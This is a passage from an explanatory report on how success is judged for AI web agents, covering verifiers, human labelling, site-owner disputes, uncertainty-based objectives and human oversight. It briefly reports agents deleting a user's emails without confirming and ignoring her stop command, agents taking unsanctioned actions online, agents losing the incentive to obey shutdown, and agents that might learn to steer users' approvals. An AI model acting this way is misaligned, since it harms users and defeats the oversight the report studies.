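Someone also has to decide which faults are too small to matter. The verifier's main developer introduced a distinction between nitpicks and critical failures after seeing the verifier fail attempts over trivial points. One agent had lost credit for stating without proof that most courses on Coursera can be audited for free. A coding agent that later continued the work added an explicit test of whether a reasonable user would find the output useful, and a list of faults to ignore, such as approximate walking times. These additions corrected more than ten wrong rejections.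 The coding agent was trying to match labels that an in-house team had given to 140 attempts, so its standard for a reasonable user partly reflects that team's opinions.

### Correct answers that the agent did not check

The people who label attempts can also set a standard that no user asked for. In OSReward, Sun and colleagues tell both the annotators and the judges they test to fail any answer that the agent did not obtain or verify through the environment, even if it is correct. If a user asks which of two airports is closer to a hotel and the agent answers correctly from memory, the attempt counts as a failure even though the user has what they wanted.

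This rule makes sense for training. Without it, an agent that guessed correctly would earn the same reward as one that looked up the answer, so training would give agents no reason to look. Guessing would do little harm for distances between airports and hotels, but a lot for ticket prices. The rule is harder to defend as a measure of how useful an agent is, because it counts some tasks as failures even though the user was satisfied.

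In practice, the reasonable-user standard is closer to this rule than its wording suggests. The Universal Verifier also fails claims that have no basis in the evidence, and answers for which the agent didn't look at everything it needed, even though a user who looks only at the result would accept a lucky guess. It is more lenient about what an agent may infer. For example, if no page of a site shows a booking form, the agent may report that the business doesn't take bookings online. These rules decide many verdicts, but most of them aren't clear from the phrase "reasonable user".

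Sun and colleagues' annotators decided part of the standard for success before any agent attempted a task. They wrote about 1,500 candidate tasks for OSReward, and other annotators removed those that were ambiguous, impossible to answer or unrelated to what the environment offered. About 800 tasks remained, including open-ended ones that no programmatic check could score. The screening makes sense for a test of judges, since an ambiguous request may have no single correct verdict. But users' requests aren't screened this way, so a judge's accuracy on OSReward may overstate its accuracy on them.

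### How far people agree

Two annotators labelled each of 103 attempts by Fara-7B for Rosset and colleagues, and agreed on the outcome of 79.6% of them. Cohen's kappa discounts the agreement that would have occurred by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Their kappa of 0.57 implies that they would have agreed on about 53% of the attempts by chance. Their actual agreement was a little over halfway from that level to perfect agreement, which researchers usually describe as moderate.

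After the annotators read the verifier's verdicts and reasons, their agreement rose to 82.5%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell to 0.53. They marked more attempts as failures, which raised the agreement expected by chance to about 63%. They agreed 72.8% of the time, both before and after, on whether the agent had worked well regardless of the result, and kappa for that question fell from 0.45 to 0.40. Rosset and colleagues conclude that judging the process is more subjective than judging the outcome.

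Two people can disagree because one of them overlooked something or because they apply different standards to the same facts. The verifier's explanations should mainly help with oversights. They led annotators to change 34 outcome verdicts, yet the number of attempts on which the two annotators disagreed fell only from 21 to 18. This suggests that both had often missed the same fact and both corrected their verdicts. Different standards probably account for a larger share of the remaining 18 disagreements, although some annotators may have stuck to a mistake.

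Labels from different projects can conflict in the same way. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues applied their guidelines to 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench annotators had marked as successes, and rejected 8. Rosset and colleagues call this a false positive rate of 27%, but it is the share of accepted attempts that the expert rejected, so it corresponds to a precision of 73%.

In one rejected attempt, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. This looks more like an annotator's oversight than a difference in standards, though someone who interpreted "desktop screenshot" loosely might disagree. Several error rates in earlier sections use labels from AgentRewardBench, so those rates would change if its annotators had followed a stricter standard.

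### The same attempts, scored again

Rosset and colleagues used the Universal Verifier to rescore attempts by Fara-7B and a GPT-5-based agent at web tasks from WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench. The process column gives the share of attempts that earned at least 80% of their rubric points.

| Tasks and agent | Benchmark's own judge | Universal Verifier, process | Universal Verifier, outcome |
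|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 74.6% | 49.0% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 32.2% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 62.0% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench, Fara-7B | 39.6% | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench, GPT-5 | 62.5% | 63.5% | 39.9% |

GPT-5 outscores Fara-7B under both the benchmarks' own judges and the verifier, but the size of its lead depends on which is used. On WebVoyager, the lead grows from 16 points under the benchmark's judge to 33 under the verifier's outcome verdict. On WebTailBench, it shrinks from 23 points to 17. Most of the verifier's developers work at Microsoft, and Fara-7B is a Microsoft agent, but the verifier lowers Fara-7B's reported performance, so it is less likely that they chose a standard to flatter their own product.

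The last two columns are the best evidence of how much the standard matters, because the same verifier scored the same attempts on both process and outcome. The outcome scores are 8 to 24 points lower.

The drop from 74.6% to 37.9% is harder to interpret because the two judges differ in accuracy as well as in what they accept. If their error rates on WebVoyager were the same as on the second set of human-labelled attempts, the first score would imply that people would have accepted about 52% of Fara-7B's attempts, and the second would imply about 49%.

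On that calculation, the two scores are compatible with a single human standard, and judge errors explain nearly all of the gap. But the result depends heavily on the error rates used, and those from the first labelled set give 95% and 55%. Human annotators who scored Fara-7B on WebVoyager directly gave it 62%. The drop therefore can't be attributed to a stricter standard alone, though it is still a good reason to check who scored each agent before comparing results.

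Two ways of judging success can also produce the same overall score but disagree on individual attempts. On WebTailBench, Fara-7B scored 39.6% under both the benchmark's judge and the verifier's process score, but the two disagreed on about a quarter of the attempts.

A developer could separate the judge's errors from differences of standard by giving people and the judge the same written standard and evidence. If careful reviewers agree with each other but not with the judge, the judge is probably wrong, and a better model or more screenshots may help. If careful reviewers disagree about what the standard requires, someone has to change it, because it doesn't settle whether those attempts succeeded.

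### Success under the developer's rules

A developer serves many users and may have to answer for what its agent does to other people, so it has reason to set rules that individual users can't waive. It may also need rules for matters a user's instructions don't cover, such as spending money.

Under Rosset and colleagues' scheme, success can depend on what the user has authorised. An agent that stops before a purchase succeeds if the user hasn't authorised the purchase and fails if they have. The first verdict might surprise a user who expected the item to arrive, but training on the opposite verdict would teach the agent to spend money without permission.

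Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) made obedience to rules part of the score in *ST-WebAgentBench*, a test of web agents in business software. Each of its 222 tasks comes with policies, for example that the agent must obtain the user's consent before certain actions. Their main measure, completion under policy, is

counted success = task completed × all applicable policies obeyed,

where each term is 1 for yes and 0 for no. They tested three agents, whose average score on this measure was less than two-thirds of their ordinary completion rate. More than a third of the completed tasks therefore involved at least one broken policy.

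Multiplying the two terms prevents an agent from making up for a violation by doing the rest of the task well. If the developer instead subtracted a small penalty for each violation, an agent could still increase its expected reward by breaking a rule whenever that made success much more likely. But multiplying makes rewards rarer, so a weak agent would have less to learn from.

The measure also covers only written policies, so an agent that obeys all of them may still do something the user or the site owner objects to. Levy and colleagues used the measure to test agents, not to train them.

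### The owner of the website

A site's owner pays for the servers, deals with fraud and disputed orders, and sets the terms of use. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is about whether an owner can keep out an agent sent by a customer.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Smith wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), a US federal appeals court opinion, that the Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on how to proceed. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. Perplexity chose not to include a label in the Assistant's web traffic that would have let Amazon identify it as an AI agent and block it.

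Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and California's equivalent. In March 2026, a district judge temporarily barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The appeals court suspended the ban while it considered the case.

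On 4 August, the court lifted the ban. It reasoned that the law punishes a person or company that accesses a computer without authorisation, while the Assistant is only a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's, so on the facts before the court it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. It also noted that courts must read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's interpretation might have exposed ordinary users to prosecution.

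Amazon also argued that the Assistant might shop badly for customers by not choosing the best price, delivery method or product. In effect, the site owner was claiming to speak for users about what counts as success. The court considered this weak evidence of harm to Amazon, and said it was unclear how much users who had chosen the Assistant would blame it for a worse experience.

The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may legally access online platforms. But Smith wrote that it did not create a new legal regime for AI agents or decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. Amazon could still regulate access through the terms of service its customers accept.

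Amazon then asked all the court's judges to reconsider the ruling, as reported in Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Later that month, Amazon turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, and showed people who sent Muse to its shop a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon holds that services that buy on a customer's behalf should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision not to take part.

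At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had removed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case continues, and the August ruling concerned only a temporary ban.

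A judge that sees only the request and the screenshots would usually accept a purchase that broke a shop's conditions. Whether it should depends partly on what the shop objects to. Some of Amazon's complaints concern security, including its claim that Muse appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see users' passwords or payment methods. Other complaints are commercial. Amazon told reporters that agents bypass the personalised features of its shopping pages, while Perplexity says Amazon objects because agents don't look at its advertisements.

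A developer could reasonably mark an attempt as failed if the agent ignored a clear refusal of access, without also rewarding agents for browsing the way the site's owner would like. Someone would still have to read each site's terms to make this distinction, and few training systems include that step.

An agent's actions can also affect people who have no contract with anyone involved. If an agent in training tries eight times to reserve tables at the same restaurant, other diners may find it full. A judge that evaluates one attempt at a time will not detect this.

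### Leaving the objective uncertain

Another proposal is that the agent should not treat any standard as final, but stay uncertain about what the user wants and try to find out. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game in which a person and a robot share the reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

Here, s is the current situation, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ represents what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates them as it observes the human's behaviour. Because the human and the robot share a reward, the robot benefits from learning what the human wants whenever this could improve its actions.

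For a single decision, the value of asking a question that reveals θ is the expected reward from choosing after hearing the answer, minus the best expected reward without it:

value of asking = E[max R(a; θ)] − max E[R(a; θ)],

where a is the agent's choice and E is the average over the possible values of θ. In an invented example, an agent believes there is a 70% chance that the user will take any flight and a 30% chance that they refuse to leave before 11 a.m. A cheap 1 a.m. flight is worth 10 to the first kind of user and −20 to the second. A more expensive midday flight is worth 6 to both.

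If the agent doesn't ask the user, it should book the midday flight, which is worth 6, because the cheap flight has an expected value of only 1. If it does ask, the expected value rises to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. Asking therefore adds 2.8, so the agent should ask when the harm from interrupting the user is less than that.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to a reward that a developer has written. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the developer wanted in the situations they had in mind:

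P(θ | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | θ) × P(θ).

The first term on the right is high if the written reward leads to behaviour in the training environment that would be good according to θ. In the paper's example, a designer specifies how a robot should treat grass and dirt but doesn't consider lava. Because the training environment has no lava, the written reward works equally well there whatever the designer thinks of lava. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava, and a cautious robot avoids it. Similarly, a web agent trained on sites without insurance offers could treat a pre-ticked insurance box as something its reward doesn't cover.

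The main objection is that the agent still needs correct assumptions about what people might want and how their behaviour reveals it. If the agent in the flight example were 99% sure that the user would take any flight, it would value asking at only 0.26, even if the user would refuse some flights. If it had never considered that departure times might matter, it would see no value in asking about them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which errors in the agent's assumed reward remove its incentive to obey a shutdown instruction. Broader assumptions reduce this risk but give the agent more things to ask about.

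The game also includes only one human. It treats the user's wishes as the objective and offers no way to weigh them against those of an airline or another passenger. It therefore addresses unclear requests, but not a conflict like the one between Amazon and its customers.

The two original papers tested their methods in small simulated grid worlds. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach up to the game Minecraft in *AssistanceZero*, which trains an assistant to infer what a person is building and help build it. There seems to be no published test of these methods on a web agent.

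A developer can reward an agent for asking questions without giving it explicit probabilities. When a request lacks necessary information, Rosset and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the agent asks for it. If the agent guesses instead, the attempt fails when the result doesn't match what the user intended. But an agent trained on this rule might learn to ask about everything, unless unnecessary questions also counted as failures. If a screen like OSReward's had removed ambiguous requests from the training tasks, the agent would have little chance to learn when to ask.

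### One booking under each standard

In another invented example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight from Seattle to Boston on 3 June through Site A, and authorises it to pay. The agent instead uses Site B, whose terms forbid AI agents, and buys the first ticket it sees without checking other fares. The ticket happens to be the cheapest on sale, and the agent adds nothing else to the order.

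| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user, looking at the ticket | Success | The route, date and price are right, unless the user had a reason for naming Site A |
| Programmatic check of orders on Site A | Failure | There is no order on Site A |
| Universal Verifier | Probably failure | It may forgive the change of site, but the agent never compared fares |
| OSReward's annotation rule | Failure | The agent did not verify that the fare was the cheapest |
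| Developer's rule on payments | Success | The user authorised the payment |
| Completion under policy, if site terms are among the policies | Failure | Site B forbids AI agents |
| Owner of Site B | Failure | The agent was not allowed on the site |

If the agent had sorted the fares by price before buying, the booking would pass under OSReward's rule and probably under the Universal Verifier, but the other verdicts would stay the same. If it had booked the same ticket on Site A, and Site A allowed agents, the booking would pass the programmatic check and the site's owner would have no objection, but the agent would still have found the cheapest fare by luck. An agent that was uncertain about the objective might have asked whether the user would accept another site. The user could accept the change, but their consent wouldn't give the agent permission to use Site B.

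## What human oversight adds, and what it costs

Whatever standard a developer chooses, people still have to check that the judge applies it and that the agent meets it. They can do this before the agent starts, while it trains, while it works for a user, or after it has finished. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers who use software agents similarly set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result.

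| When people intervene | Errors they can catch | Errors they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the task and its criteria | Ambiguous or impossible requests, requirements nobody asked for | Actions that nobody foresaw |
| Auditing verdicts during training | Failures the judge accepts, successes it rejects | Rare errors, and failures hidden in a long record |
| Confirming or taking over during use | Unwanted purchases, messages and deletions | Earlier mistakes that the confirmation request doesn't show |
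| Reviewing afterwards | Harm that appears later, patterns across many tasks | Defects in work that looks finished |

### Approving the task and its criteria

A mistake in the criteria affects every attempt at a task. Rosset and colleagues found that early rubrics added requirements nobody had asked for, such as a hotel's street address. Anyone who compared the rubric with the request could have removed that requirement before an agent attempted the task.

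Approving tasks takes little reviewer time per attempt because an agent attempts each task many times. The agent that Yang and colleagues trained made about 54,000 attempts at roughly 2,200 tasks, or about 25 per task. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each task, reviewing them all would take about 180 hours, or 12 seconds per attempt.

A reviewer can't settle everything in advance. Conditional criteria, which the Universal Verifier drops when they don't apply, cover only circumstances the rubric's author anticipated, so they don't help when an agent does something nobody thought to forbid.

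### How many attempts people can audit

During training, people can read a sample of attempts and compare their own verdicts with the judge's. Sun and colleagues spent 800 hours on OSReward's 1,019 trajectories, or about 47 minutes each. That time covers the full review process, including writing reasons, checking the hard cases a second time, and labelling 109 trajectories that they then discarded. They read each of the 1,128 trajectories three times, so a single reading took at most about 14 minutes on average.

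The table applies both rates to the 54,000 attempts in the OpenWebRL run.

| Share audited | Attempts | Hours with full review | Hours with a single reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54,000 | 42,400 | 12,600 |
| 10% | 5,400 | 4,240 | 1,260 |
| 1% | 540 | 424 | 126 |
| 0.2% | 108 | 85 | 25 |

Full review of every attempt would take one person more than 20 years. A small research group could probably review about 1%, which would take one person three weeks if each attempt were read once, or nearly eleven weeks with full review. A company might review 10%, reading each attempt once. The actual hours would be somewhat lower, because Yang and colleagues stopped attempts after 15 steps, and later 30, while some in OSReward ran to 100.

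At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, a fully reviewed label costs about $16, more than 1,000 times as much as a verdict from GPT-4.1. Fully reviewing 1% of the attempts in a run would cost about $8,500, roughly 16 times as much as using GPT-4.1 to judge all of them.

A 1% sample is more useful than it sounds because its precision depends mainly on how many attempts it contains and hardly at all on the size of the run. If 20% of the accepted attempts were really failures, a random sample of 540 of them would usually estimate that rate to within 3.4 percentage points. If the developer splits the sample across five checks during training, the margin for each check grows to about 7.5 points.

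Rare errors are much harder to find. If the agent does something harmful once in 1,000 attempts, it will do so about 54 times in the run, and a 1% sample has a 58% chance of missing all of them. A developer could improve the odds by also reading attempts on which two judges disagree, or those containing a payment or a message to another person. Some of the sample should stay random, since judges share many mistakes and two of them may both mark a failed attempt as a success.

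Careful human labels also contain errors. When senior reviewers re-examined 373 attempts being considered for OSReward's hard set, they corrected 18 wrong labels. These attempts were harder than ordinary ones, but three people had already read each one. A developer who can afford only one reading per attempt should expect more mistakes.

### Whether auditors notice the failure

For Rosset and colleagues' second set of human labels, annotators who had practised on 10 attempts with known labels judged each attempt before and after seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly all from success to failure. One interpretation is that even careful readers miss failures in long records. In one task, the agent had to provide a list of neighbourhood maps for Brooklyn. It reached the right page of the transit authority's website and extracted the names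 of the maps, but never gave the list to the user. An annotator who had first thought the attempt close to correct wrote that they learned from the verifier's explanation to separate "found the info" from "delivered the info". The same annotator thought such misses often came at the very end of an attempt, after a search that looked sound.

The annotators may instead have deferred to the verifier. Of their 34 changes, 33 moved towards its verdict. A detailed explanation from a system that seems to have checked every screenshot is hard to contradict, especially for someone with many more attempts to read.

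The published error rates suggest that the annotators didn't automatically defer to the verifier. The rates imply that the annotators at first passed about 19 attempts that the verifier failed, and still passed about 6 of these after reading its reasons, so they changed their verdict in roughly two-thirds of these cases. Together with the specific oversights that the annotator described, this makes missed failures a better explanation than deference for many of the changes, though probably not for all.

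A firmer answer would need two comparisons that the study didn't include. In the first, some annotators would review each attempt again without help, since a second look alone may reveal mistakes. In the second, other annotators would read persuasive explanations for verdicts known to be wrong. If they often accepted those verdicts too, a developer couldn't treat annotators' agreement with a judge as independent confirmation.

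The order that Rosset and colleagues used is sensible for auditing, because an auditor who sees the judge's verdict first can repeat the judge's error in the human label. Recording the auditor's verdict before and after they read the judge's explanation takes little extra work, and the difference shows how much the judge influenced the auditor.

### Confirming risky actions

While an agent is in use, a person can stop a mistake before it has any effect. Google's Auto Browse, an agent built into the Chrome browser, can find a product and fill in the order form but stops before the final checkout. Jacobs reports in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"* that users don't have to watch it work, because it alerts them when it finishes or needs permission for something sensitive, such as using a password or making a payment.

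A user who reads the order summary can catch a wrong date or an unrequested warranty, but can't tell from it that the agent overlooked a cheaper flight three pages earlier. The summary also comes too late to prevent harm from earlier steps, such as entering personal details on an untrustworthy site.

A user's stop command is dependable only if the software around the agent enforces it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

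A fixed list of sensitive actions is easy to enforce but leaves out many actions that matter on particular sites. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, trained models to predict the risk of each action before the agent takes it. Trained annotators explored 193 websites and labelled 4,939 actions at three levels:

- safe, for actions with no lasting effect, such as typing a review without submitting it;
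- low risk, for minor and reversible changes that affect only the user, such as adding an item to a cart;
- high risk, for actions that are hard to reverse or affect other people, such as sending an email or scheduling a test drive.

The user chooses the risk level at which the agent must pause. When it pauses, they can approve the action, reject it so that the agent looks for a safer alternative, or change it themselves. A user who wants warnings only about high-risk actions wouldn't be warned about an unrequested item in the cart, even though the Universal Verifier would fail the finished attempt because of it.

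Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 37% to 80% and the share of high-risk actions it recognised from 20% to 76%. The general-purpose models that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2025 were less than 60% accurate on average, though newer ones may do better. The trained model recognised 90% of high-risk actions on new websites in familiar fields, but only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which its training had left out.

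Zheng and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use, and point out that even a model with 95% recall would let through one risky action in 20. The models also raise false alarms, each of which gives the user another request to read. For example, they may flag a "Checkout" button as high risk although clicking it only opens the next page.

### Approval by habit

Confirmation helps only if users consider what they are approving. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent. Refusing a request may not stop the agent, because agents are designed to look for another route.

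*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports about agents that handle people's files partly to failures of user review. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A web agent that asks permission to click "Continue" poses the same problem if a box for travel insurance is already ticked on the page. Because the sample consists of reports, it can't show how often approval fails in ordinary use.

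Yan measured approvals more directly. In August 2026, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of those that went beyond the tasks (96 of 238), spending about eight seconds on each decision.

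Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling, so they were clearly not approving everything by reflex. Some of the unrequested actions may have been welcome. However, 12 let it read private messages and 11 let it buy a $25 lounge pass that the task hadn't called for. Nobody stood to lose real money or privacy, so people might be more careful with their own accounts.

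Asking less often didn't make people stricter. In a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and left participants to decide on the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause much fatigue, so the benefit of asking less could be larger over weeks of use.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could let the assistant go ahead, require it to ask first, or forbid the action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions the assistant asked them about. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan can't establish this, partly because some of the group joined after random assignment had ended.

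The model's missed warnings and the user's mistaken approvals add up. Suppose a model flags 76% of an agent's unwanted high-risk actions, as WebGuard's model does for high-risk actions in general, and the user approves 40% of those it flags. Then more than half go through: 24% without a request for approval and about 30% with the user's approval. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different kinds of action.

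Watching the agent continuously can work better. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on pages designed to manipulate users, for example through misleading defaults. The manipulation succeeded less often with supervision in 14 of 16 tasks, mainly because people often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But some participants missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the browser. Someone who has to watch every step also saves little time by using an agent.

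Approvals are an unreliable reward for training agents, even though users supply them for free. An approval given after eight seconds is weak evidence that the user wanted the action, and an agent rewarded for approvals could learn to ask in ways that make agreement likely. Rejections and corrections are probably more informative, because they take users some effort.

### When a person finishes the task

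An agent can also hand over a task that it can't complete. Meta has tested human callers for Muse, its personal agent, which phones US businesses to make appointments, check stock and collect quotes. Some businesses refuse to deal with an automated caller. Drawing on Reuters' account of internal posts, Shivam reports in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that one insurance company repeatedly hung up when it recognised the AI. Meta let half of its employees pass such calls to trained contractors.

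A Meta vice-president reported that the human callers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time, compared with a lower, unspecified rate for the AI alone. This is an internal claim, with no information about which calls the humans handled. Employees also worried that contractors would see private information, and one reported that a contractor had made a racist remark during a call. Meta said that feedback had been overwhelmingly positive and that it was using the test to add safety and privacy protections before any public release.

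Google's Duplex, an earlier system for booking by phone, gives a better idea of how much labour such help can take. In 2019, Google said that about a quarter of its calls started with a person. Of the calls that the AI started, 15% needed human intervention, so a person took part in about 36% of all calls.

Success is harder to measure when a human takes over a task. If a human caller books the table, the user has what they wanted, but the agent didn't make the booking. Counting this as the agent's success during training will reward the agent for getting stuck. If every handover counts as a failure, the agent may learn to continue when it should stop. A developer could give partial credit for a handover if the agent explained the obstacle, much as the Universal Verifier's process score does for blocked tasks.

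### Reviewing afterwards

People who review a task after it ends can use evidence that didn't exist earlier, such as a cancelled reservation or an unexpected charge. They can also find patterns across many users, just as METR found patterns across many agents when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They can't reverse a non-refundable purchase, but they can supply new tasks and labels for the next round of training.

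Reviewers may still stop checking too soon. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents that wrote code with hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Dhanorkar likewise found developers treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

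Someone checking a web agent's hotel booking could read the confirmation page carefully but miss a problem in the cancellation terms because they never opened them. A user's confidence in the result is therefore weak evidence for a developer that the task succeeded. Giving reviewers a specific thing to check for each requirement would help.

Reviewers also need to look at more than the result. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. This isn't an estimate of the rate in everyday use. Even at this rate, a reviewer who read 10 of the 122 runs at random would have a 41% chance of seeing no such action. An agent may also complete its task in such a run, so a review of only failed tasks could miss these actions entirely.

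### What Article 14 requires

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A confirmation button that people press by habit would arguably not meet these requirements.

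Article 14 of the EU AI Act probably doesn't apply to most web agents that shop or book travel, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential services. An agent that a company uses to screen job applications would probably be covered, even if the same model also books flights. The article concerns systems in use, so it doesn't itself require anyone to audit the judgments of success used to train an agent.
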